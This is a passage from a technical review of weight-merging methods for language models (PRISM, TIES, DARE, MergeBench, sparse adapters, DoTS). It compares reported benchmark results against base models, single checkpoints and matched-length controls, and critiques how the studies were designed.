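4. Otherwise set a threshold t = σ√(2 ln n), where n is the number of merged weights in the layer. Set averaged updates smaller than t to zero, and move the rest toward zero by t. This is called soft thresholding.
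5. If fewer than 0.1% of a matrix's updates survive, lower its threshold to the smallest size among its largest 0.1%, and repeat the soft thresholding.
6. Multiply the result by c and add it to the base model.

The threshold comes from work on signal denoising. Among n independent, normally distributed values with standard deviation σ, the largest is unlikely to be much above σ√(2 ln n). For a layer of a 7B model, this means an averaged update must exceed about 6.2σ to be kept.

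PRISM therefore removes small averaged updates and shrinks large ones. In the ten-weight example (skipping the rescaling in step 1), σ is 0.22 and the threshold t is 0.47. The largest averaged update has magnitude 0.46, so PRISM removes every update and returns the base model. With half that threshold, the averages at weights 1, 2 and 8 would shrink from 0.40, 0.29 and −0.46 to 0.16, 0.05 and −0.22, and the rest would become zero.

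Step 3 is meant to protect one-sided skills, but it is also why PRISM did not repair the two missed failures. Their cancellation shares were 3.6% and 1.3%, so PRISM returned the same broken merges as task arithmetic.

Shrinking can also remove real gains. A plain average of two Llama 3.1 8B specialists, one for reasoning and one for general instructions, scored 62.6, compared with 59.6 for PRISM and 59.3 for the base model. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend PRISM only for merges above the cut-off.

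### The mathematics and code merge

The main experiment merges the Qwen2.5-7B Math and Coder specialists. The first column is the average score on the six benchmarks, which mostly test the base model's general abilities. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems than GSM8K.

| Model | Six benchmarks | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.0 | 56.7 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 38.2 |
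| Math specialist | 61.5 | 34.1 | 56.2 | 83.8 | 53.6 |
| Coder specialist | 64.8 | 59.8 | 68.4 | 82.4 | 41.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 49.5 | 13.4 | 27.4 | 23.0 | 5.8 |
| TIES | 61.1 | 17.7 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 24.6 |
| DELLA | 60.3 | 17.7 | 42.4 | 64.0 | 22.0 |
| PRISM | 67.8 | 51.2 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 30.2 |

PRISM prevents the collapse. Its six-benchmark average matches the base model's within the margin of error (at most 0.8 points for each average) and is 6.7 points higher than TIES's.

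In this merge, however, the threshold was so high that the 0.1% minimum in step 5, rather than disagreement between the specialists, set the amount of pruning in every layer. Doubling or tripling the threshold produced exactly the same model. In effect, PRISM kept the largest 0.1% of averaged updates in each matrix and shortened them.

When Lee and colleagues kept the same updates at full size instead of shortening them, the six-benchmark average fell to 63.4, mostly because of lower scores on tasks that require writing out an answer. The merged update was almost six times as long as PRISM's.

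#### A control of the same length

PRISM's final update is only 2.2% as long as the plain average, so its advantage might come from changing the base model very little. Lee and colleagues controlled for this by scaling the plain average down uniformly to the same length as PRISM's update. The Breadcrumbs experiments had no such control. The coding scores below use c = 0.5 and a different prompt and scoring system from the table above.

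| Merge | Length compared with the average | Six benchmarks, c = 0.5 | Six benchmarks, c = 1 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 | 62.8 | 69.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 100% | 49.5 | 28.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TIES | 80% | 61.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Same weights as PRISM, full size | 12.6% | 63.4 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 60.1 |
| PRISM | 2.2% | 67.8 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 71.2 |
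| Average shrunk to the same length | 2.2% | 68.1 | 68.0 | 62.2 | 69.6 |

On general abilities, shrinking all weight changes equally works as well as PRISM at c = 0.5 and better at c = 1, so restoring these abilities doesn't require choosing which changes to shrink. The recovery also can't be credited to averaging before pruning, because TIES changed the weights much more overall. Other methods could also avoid the collapse with a small coefficient. For example, AdaMerging reached 67.9 at c = 0.1, though it used unlabelled text to tune its coefficients.

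PRISM beats both the control and the base model on these coding tests, but it leads the base by only five problems out of 164 on HumanEval and five out of 378 on MBPP. With the first table's prompts, the same merged model solved nine fewer HumanEval problems than the base. The apparent coding gain depends on the test format and is too small to show that PRISM kept much of the Coder specialist's skill.

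#### Does more of the update bring more skill?

Lee and colleagues also varied the coefficient. The first four score columns are averages over the six benchmarks, and the last two show PRISM's results on one mathematics test and one coding test.

| c | Task arithmetic | TIES | DELLA | PRISM | PRISM, MATH-500 | PRISM, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63.4 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 68.0 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
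| 0.5 | 49.5 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 67.8 | 30.2 | 51.2 |
| 0.7 | 35.1 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 67.9 | 27.0 | 47.0 |
| 1.0 | 28.8 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 64.8 | 12.6 | 39.0 |

PRISM tolerates a wide range of coefficients, as expected for such a short update. But its MATH-500 score falls as the coefficient c increases, and even at c = 0.3 it is 5.6 points below the base model's. If the surviving updates carried the Math specialist's skill, increasing c should raise the score toward 53.6. The six-benchmark average barely reflects this loss until c = 1.

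The result is even clearer with instruction-tuned versions of the two specialists, because the Coder specialist has more coding skill to lose. It scores 81.7% on HumanEval, compared with 57.3% for the base model and 48.8% for the PRISM merge. On MBPP, the specialist scores 70.0%, while the base model and the merge both score 63.4%. For this pair, PRISM mostly returns to the base model, so someone who needs the base model's general abilities could simply use it without merging.

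## Merged language models against their base and their best single checkpoint

Several broader studies of language models measure how often a merged model beats the base model, and a few compare merged models with single checkpoints. Their results differ, largely because they merged different kinds of specialist models and tested different abilities.

### Merging a mixed collection of public checkpoints

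Hitit and colleagues studied merging whatever fine-tuned models are available. Their four base models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 at 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each, they collected twelve public checkpoints. The Llama 3B set includes models specialised in mathematics and code, but also one for evaluating offers on the television programme *Shark Tank* and one with its refusals removed.

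They merged random subsets of two to ten checkpoints, with fifteen subsets per size, and also merged all twelve. They averaged each model's accuracy over the sixteen benchmarks. These benchmarks mostly test the base model's general abilities, although one Qwen checkpoint, judging by its name, was trained on one of them, a set of medical exam questions.

Fine-tuning alone usually lowered the average score. Only twelve of the 48 checkpoints beat their base model, and the checkpoints scored 1.1 points below it on average. The table gives the share of merges that beat the base and the mean difference in points, averaged over the four base models. There is only one twelve-checkpoint merge per base model.

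| Method | 2 merged | 4 merged | 8 merged | 12 merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic (plain average) | 49%, −0.02 | 88%, +0.50 | 100%, +0.87 | 100%, +1.02 |
| TIES | 78%, +0.11 | 85%, +0.14 | 85%, +0.17 | 75%, +0.13 |
| Model Stock | 53%, +0.02 | 77%, +0.06 | 82%, +0.10 | 100%, +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | 22%, −1.41 | 22%, −1.75 | 17%, −2.00 | 0%, −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 33%, −0.47 | 30%, −1.23 | 10%, −2.70 | 0%, −5.36 |

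The last two are subspace methods, which use singular value decomposition to work on directions instead of individual weights. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions of each task vector, makes them perpendicular across specialists and adds them. Iso-C gives every direction in the merged update the same strength. A third, Subspace Boosting, raises the weakest directions to a minimum strength. Adding it to task arithmetic raised the score by 1.07 points with twelve checkpoints but lowered it by 4.5 with two.

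#### Why the plain average did best

Hitit and colleagues explain the results by how far each merged model moves from the base model. The twelve task vectors are nearly perpendicular, so averaging cancels most of the change. The plain average generally stayed within a distance of 50 from the base, while TSV-Merge and Iso-C often moved 100 to 300, and further on the 8B models.

The coefficients may explain this more than the subspaces do. Iso-C replaces all the singular values with their mean, which can never make an update longer, because the square of a mean is at most the mean of the squares. Yet its updates were at least twice as long as the plain average, so it must have started from something longer, probably the unscaled sum of the task vectors. When Hitit and colleagues used the unscaled sum in task arithmetic, accuracy also fell quickly as the coefficient rose. They report coefficient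 sweeps for task arithmetic and TIES but not for TSV-Merge or Iso-C, so smaller coefficients might have prevented much of the damage.

TIES lost accuracy steadily as the coefficient rose, so the experiments used 0.1, the smallest value tried, and kept the largest 10% of updates. With only a tenth of the update applied, the merge could hardly gain or lose much accuracy. TIES worked best with a very low keep rate or one near 100%, where it hardly trims. So trimming brought no visible benefit here, but the small gains in the table don't show that it did harm.

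They also chose these settings on the same sixteen benchmarks they report, using merges of all twelve checkpoints. This matters little for the plain average, because its accuracy barely changed for coefficients between 0.1 and 1.9. A coefficient of 0.1 gives nearly the base model, so the flat curve shows how small a one-point gain is. The gains from CASS on MMLU were similarly small.

A useful control would shrink one checkpoint's task vector, as WiSE-FT does, to the length of the merged one. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain depends on merging twelve checkpoints.

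#### The comparison with the best checkpoint

Hitit and colleagues also report that the average of all twelve beats the best single checkpoint by 0.8 points on Llama 3B, 1.7 on Qwen3 4B and 1.5 on Qwen3 8B, but scores 0.6 points lower on Llama 8B.

The checkpoint reported as the best can't be the best, however. For Qwen3 4B it scores 54.5, but nine of the twelve checkpoints score higher in the paper's own figures. Three of those beat the base model's 55.3, so the merge's lead over the true best is at most 0.9 points and may be negative. For Qwen3 8B, four checkpoints beat the base, so the lead is at most 0.7 points. For each Llama model, two checkpoints outscore the reported best. The merge of Llama 8B checkpoints therefore scores more than 0.6 points below the true best. For the other three base models, it is unknown whether the merge or the true best checkpoint scores higher.

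#### Two separate domains

A smaller experiment merged three medical and three mathematics specialists fine-tuned from each Qwen3 model. With both TIES and task arithmetic, the merge of all six did about as well on medical questions as a merge of the three medical specialists alone, and about as well on mathematics as a merge of the three mathematics specialists.

Hitit and colleagues conclude that the trouble in their main experiment comes from merging checkpoints with no clear roles. That is plausible, but comparing merges only with each other does not rule out that both stayed so close to the base model that neither had much specialist skill to lose.

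### Merging specialists in five distinct skills

He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), from the group that developed Localize-and-Stitch, trained their own specialists for *MergeBench*, which avoided the problem of unclear roles. They started from eight base models: the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. From each, they trained five specialists, one each for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety.

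Each merge has two scores. The first is its normalised performance on the five skills. The second is its score on six tests of general abilities, divided by the base model's score. These tests cover exam knowledge, reading comprehension, questions about documents and translation from French. The table gives averages over the eight base models.

| Method | Specialists' performance kept (%) | Base model's abilities kept (%) |
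|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.1 | 91.0 |
| Task arithmetic, tuned coefficient | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| DARE | 83.1 | 87.1 |
| TIES | 84.8 | 91.7 |
| Consensus Merging | 87.6 | 89.8 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, largest updates | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, learned masks | 89.7 | 87.8 |

No method fully kept the base model's general abilities on average. The instruction-tuned Gemma 9B was an encouraging exception: with Consensus Merging, a single merged model reached 101.3% of the base model's general abilities and 106.5% of the performance of five specialists, each tested only in its own field. This may mean that fine-tuning had done little to improve an already well-trained model.

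The one-point gain over the base model in the in-the-wild study is compatible with the losses here. Hitit and colleagues averaged up to twelve nearly perpendicular task vectors, which leaves a very small change, and tested mostly with multiple-choice questions. MergeBench uses only five task vectors, most of its methods apply them more strongly, and several of its tests require written answers.

#### What sparsity contributes

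He et al. credit small coefficients and sparsity with protecting general abilities. The evidence for coefficients is clearer. Task arithmetic usually needed a larger coefficient than the plain average, which gained 4.1 points on the five skills and lost 2.7 points on general abilities.

Sparsity shows no such consistent pattern. TIES kept the most general ability and DARE nearly the least, while the plain average, which sets nothing to zero, came within 0.7 points of TIES. That gap is too small to interpret, because two merges that are presumably equivalent differ by 0.9 points in general ability. These are task arithmetic and the plain average on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B. They have identical scores on all five skills, presumably because tuning chose a coefficient of 0.2, which makes task arithmetic the same as averaging the five models.

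The data-free version of Localize-and-Stitch, which keeps the largest updates and averages them where they overlap, gave one of the better balances between the five skills and general abilities. It beat TIES by 4.3 points on the skills and lost 1.9 on general abilities. So here, too, a method can keep the extreme updates (at least the largest 10% of each task vector) and do well. Keeping 5 to 10% had been enough on smaller models but was not enough on the larger ones, and He and colleagues searched keep rates from 10 to 50%.

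Tuning TIES and DARE also meant testing thirty combinations of keep rate and coefficient for each, which took longer than merging. The plain average needs no tuning, so He and colleagues suggest starting with it.

#### Whether larger models merge better

He et al. conclude that merging works better on larger and better-trained base models. Their results for pretrained models mostly support this. TIES kept 62% of the specialists' performance on Gemma 2B and 92% on Gemma 9B, and it kept 63% on Llama 3B and 81% on Llama 8B. But with instruction-tuned Llama, all nine methods they tested did worse at 8B than at 3B.

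Larger models also lost more of their general abilities. With TIES, the pretrained Gemma kept 99.5% of these abilities at 2B but only 81.9% at 9B, and Llama's figure fell from 97.7% to 80.8%. Size is probably not the cause, because the 8B and 9B specialists were trained with a learning rate five times as high, and the mathematics specialists among them also had reinforcement learning. Both changes could move specialists further from the base, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size.

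The better results with instruction-tuned bases have a similar weakness. These bases can follow instructions, solve problems and refuse harmful requests before specialist fine-tuning, so their normalised performance starts higher.

#### Joint training

A model trained jointly on all five skills generally did better on them than the merges, especially when the tasks didn't conflict and the data were well balanced, but it lost more of its general ability. He et al. show this in charts without listing scores, so the size of the trade-off is hard to judge. Joint training didn't measurably lower the general accuracy of Intel's small text encoder, so it doesn't always cause such a loss.

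### Training sparse updates from the start

In *Exploring Sparse Adapters for Scalable Merging of Parameter Efficient Experts*, Arnob, Su and colleagues (2025) made task vectors sparse during training, rather than pruning them afterward as the methods so far do. They fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, an instruction-tuned model with 3.8 billion parameters, separately on twenty tasks from FLAN, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions. They held out ten other FLAN tasks for testing.

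1. Start with every update at zero and train only three matrices in each attention layer, those for the queries, keys and values.
2. Every 100 steps during the first epoch, multiply each weight's update by its current gradient and select the 10% of weights with the highest products.
3. After the first epoch, fix the selection and train only those weights, about 2.4% of the model.
4. To merge, average each weight's updates over the specialists that trained it, and add the result to the base model.

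Arnob and colleagues explain step 2 as favouring weights whose gradients keep pointing the same way. This explanation is hard to follow because gradient descent moves against the gradient, so if an update and its gradient have the same sign, the next step would shrink that update. Still, the rule worked better on the merged tasks than the four alternatives they tried.

Scores are Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer.

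| Specialists | How they were combined | Twenty merged tasks | Ten held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned | Plain average | 45.3 | 39.0 |
| Fully fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | 39.4 | 25.3 |
| Fully fine-tuned | Model Breadcrumbs | 39.4 | 25.3 |
| Fully fine-tuned | TIES | 50.2 | 46.2 |
| LoRA | Plain average | 46.0 | 44.0 |
| Sparse adapters | Average where trained | 51.4 | 43.1 |
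| One model | Joint training | 77.2 | 54.0 |

Sparse training gave the best merge on the twenty tasks, but it beat TIES by only 1.2 points, and TIES did better on held-out tasks. Every merge scored much lower than the specialists it combined. The sparse specialists averaged 77.5 on their own tasks, and merging them reduced that by a third. The comparison has no score for the base model, Phi-3-mini, so it is unclear whether any merge improved on it at the held-out tasks.

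The table also includes a held-out test of a language model after its largest updates were removed, which the Breadcrumbs evidence lacks. Breadcrumbs and task arithmetic scored almost the same, and both scored far below the plain average. But the plain average is task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1/20, so task arithmetic could have scored at least 45.3 on the merged tasks with a better coefficient. If the Breadcrumbs coefficient was also poorly chosen, this result is weak evidence about the effect of removing extreme updates.

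Arnob and colleagues tested large updates more directly by comparing selection rules. When they selected the weights with the largest updates in step 2, the single specialists still scored 77.3, but their merge scored only 47.4 on the merged tasks and 36.5 on the held-out ones. The other four rules gave between 42.9 and 43.4 on held-out tasks. Selecting for size during training therefore seems to lower held-out scores by about six points. The paper doesn't report the lengths of the task vectors, so the cause could again be distance from the base. However, TIES, which keeps the largest updates of fully fine-tuned models, had the best held-out score of any merge.

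#### Where the loss comes from

To locate the interference, Arnob and colleagues tested each task using only the merged updates to the weights that its own specialist had trained. Performance was 20.6% lower than the specialist's. Adding the merged updates to all other weights lowered it by another 13.1%. Overlap accounts for about three fifths of the loss, and the rest comes from updates to weights the specialist never changed. Sparse updates with no overlap would still have caused that second part of the loss, as the earlier experiment with CLIP specialists also suggested.

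Training part of each feed-forward network instead of the attention matrices improved the merged model's performance on the twenty tasks but worsened it on held-out tasks.

### How long the specialists should train

Developers usually stop fine-tuning when validation loss is lowest. *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, a 2026 study from Amazon, tested whether this is also the best point for merging. It used Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters and five specialists per size, for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety. Each specialist was a LoRA adapter on a compressed base model, saved at eight points from a quarter to five times the usual training length.

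The best training length for the specialists depended on the merging method. Plain averaging worked best with specialists trained for a quarter to three quarters of the usual length, and lost 14 to 23 points on average by five times the usual length. TIES worked best at 1.5 to 3 times the usual length for the two smaller models and 3 to 5 times for the largest. On mathematics with the 4B model, plain averaging fell from 64.8% with the shortest training to 20.3% with the longest. TIES rose from 60.3% to a peak of 66.7% at three times the usual length.

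The study therefore recommends training past the validation optimum when using TIES or DARE. Its tables support the narrower claim that longer training improves those methods over their own results with shorter training. The scores below are averages over four skills (all but safety), at the usual training length and at the best length for each skill.

| Model | Specialists | Task arithmetic, usual | Task arithmetic, best | TIES, usual | TIES, best |
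|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 32.5 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 28.6 | 31.1 |
| 2B | 42.2 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 36.5 | 39.5 |
| 4B | 59.2 | 58.2 | 62.3 | 51.1 | 59.8 |

At 2B and 4B, task arithmetic was better than TIES in both comparisons. It had a tuned coefficient, while TIES used a fixed setting that kept half of each vector. The "best" columns combine different training lengths for different skills, so no single merged model achieved those averages, and they can't be used to show that a merge beat the specialists.

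The base model is harder to beat. On the three skills for which the study gives a 4B base score, the base averaged 48.9%, TIES at the usual length 49.3%, task arithmetic 57.8% and the specialists 59.0%. On mathematics, that TIES merge scored 54.9%, well below the base model's 61.6%.

Refusals of harmful requests followed a similar but less regular pattern. The 4B TIES merge refused 68.5% of them at three times the usual length, while plain 4B averages never refused more than 25.5%. The 2B TIES merge refused most at the usual length (36.0%) and only 16.5% at three times that length.

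#### An opposite result

The study reports that Horoi and colleagues had found the reverse in 2025. In their experiments on CLIP image models and the language model T5, training specialists for too long made TIES and DARE merges worse. They attributed this to specialists memorising difficult examples late in training, which merging then erased.

Several differences could explain the disagreement. The Qwen specialists used LoRA with sixteen directions per layer instead of eight, and Horoi and colleagues had found that more directions reduced the harm from long training. The Qwen models were also larger. Their learning rate stayed constant, so late training continued to change the weights. The 2026 results come from one model family and use a single seed for the methods that involve randomness.

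LoRA may also have limited the harm from long training. The rise in loss along the straight line between two specialists grew with training length but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the usual length. Lee and colleagues found that their failure score also grew with training length, so fully fine-tuned specialists may not merge as well after such long training.

All these tests cover the specialists' own skills, so the study doesn't measure whether longer training helps or harms a merged model on held-out tasks.

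### Combining supervised and reinforcement learning

Specialists can also differ in training method rather than training data. *Decouple before Integration* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) merged two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the same mathematics data, one with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates worked solutions, and the other with reinforcement learning, which rewards final answers that a program can check.

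The task vector from supervised training was about thirty times as long as the one from reinforcement learning, but the two improved the base model about equally. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the base model averaged 19.0, the supervised model 44.1 and the reinforcement-trained model 45.5. The length of a task vector is evidently a poor guide to its usefulness when comparing different kinds of training.

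The two vectors had opposite signs at 45% of the weights, slightly below the 50% expected by chance, though Yuan and colleagues describe this as severe interference. They report that keeping only the largest 10% of each vector lowers the conflict to 7.1%. Most of that drop comes from having fewer weights where both vectors still have an update, so it doesn't show that the remaining updates agree better.

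Their method, DoTS, has three steps:

1. Keep the largest 30% of each task vector and scale it back up to its original length.
2. Choose 64 unlabelled questions on which the two models are neither hopelessly inconsistent nor all equally certain.
3. Search for one coefficient per vector, over 100 trials. The search favours merges that give the same answer when asked repeatedly, as long as perplexity on the questions stays low.

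Each score is the average of six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Supervised, then reinforcement training | 48.2 |
| TIES | 37.8 |
| DARE | 14.5 |
| DoTS | 49.3 |
| DoTS without sparsification | 49.1 |
| DoTS, both coefficients 1 | 47.8 |
| DoTS, both coefficients 0.5 | 46.3 |

DoTS beats both of its source models and slightly beats training with the two methods in turn. Tuning the coefficients matters more than sparsification: fixing them lowers performance by up to 3.0 points, while leaving out sparsification lowers it by 0.2. Sparsification helps somewhat more without tuning, adding 0.9 points when both coefficients are fixed at 1. DARE's collapse is consistent with its earlier failures on models with large updates.

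#### A test outside mathematics

To test held-out tasks, Yuan and colleagues merged a different pair of mathematics models, ExGRPO and ReLIFT, and kept the coefficients they had found on mathematics questions. On three benchmarks of science and general knowledge, the merged model averaged 60.5, compared with 58.3 and 57.9 for the two source models.

This is one of the few cases in which a merged language model beats its best source on unfamiliar tasks, but the whole gain comes from one benchmark. On the science test GPQA, the merge scored 42.9 and the better source 37.4. On the other two benchmarks, the merge matched the better source. All the GPQA scores are multiples of 1/198, and the benchmark's smallest version has 198 questions, so the lead amounts to eleven questions. A single GPQA score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The comparison also leaves out the base model.

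#### The quality of the sources

Results on Llama 3.1 8B depended heavily on which supervised model was merged. The first was trained only on easier problems and scored 7.9. Merging it with a reinforcement-trained model that scored 8.6 produced a model that scored 9.9. A second supervised model, also trained on harder problems, scored 17.3, and its merge scored 22.6.

DoTS needs about 20 GPU-hours, which Yuan and colleagues compare with 616 or more for methods that train one model in both ways. The comparison leaves out the GPU-hours needed to train the source models, of which supervised training alone took 192. The saving is therefore much smaller for someone who must train both checkpoints than for someone who can download them.

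### When a merge beats the alternatives

Merging more checkpoints helped in the in-the-wild study, but in the FLAN experiments the merges got worse as the number of specialists rose from two to twenty. Averaging explains both results. The average of twelve perpendicular task vectors of equal length moves the model only 29% as far from the base as a single specialist, and it keeps only 8% of each specialist's update. Such a small move carries little risk on a test of general abilities, but shrinking each update that much severely weakens the specialists' skills on tests of those skills.

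Merging therefore has the best chance of beating its sources when they can each contribute to the same test. The mathematics models in DoTS meet this condition, as do the runs averaged in a model soup, although those differed mainly by chance. Specialists in unrelated narrow tasks usually do not meet it, especially when the models are small. In *ACE-Merging* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, seven GPT-2 specialists in sentence understanding averaged 82.0 on their own tasks. Merging them by plain averaging scored 56.1, and TIES and task arithmetic both scored 70.0. The paper's own method, which estimates each task's typical inputs from its task vector, reached 74.1.

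When the tasks are unrelated, a merged model's advantage over a single specialist is that it can handle more of them. A user who needs only one skill would do better with the specialist for that skill.

Larger model size probably helps merging, but the evidence is indirect. MergeBench changed the training settings along with the size. On held-out tasks, Yadav and colleagues' merges of large PaLM-2 specialists beat joint training, while on the much smaller Phi-3-mini, joint training beat merging by eight points. Size could explain the difference, but the Phi-3 model was trained jointly on twenty varied tasks, and Arnob and colleagues suspect that this variety helped it with new instructions. A test with the same tasks at both sizes would separate these explanations.

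The coefficient can matter more than the choice of method, and one that works well for one purpose can work poorly for another. In MergeBench, tuning task arithmetic on data resembling the five skills improved those skills but reduced general ability. In the CABS experiments, every merge scored below both of its specialists on Korean tasks when the coefficients were chosen on English benchmarks. DoTS transferred better, from mathematics to science questions, but both of its source models were already good at science questions.

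Someone who wants a merged model for unfamiliar data should therefore tune it on examples of that data, or at least on a varied sample of tasks that none of the specialists trained on. The final test questions must be separate from the tuning data. Otherwise, the method with the most settings has the most chances to score well, which puts the plain average at a disadvantage because it has no settings to tune.
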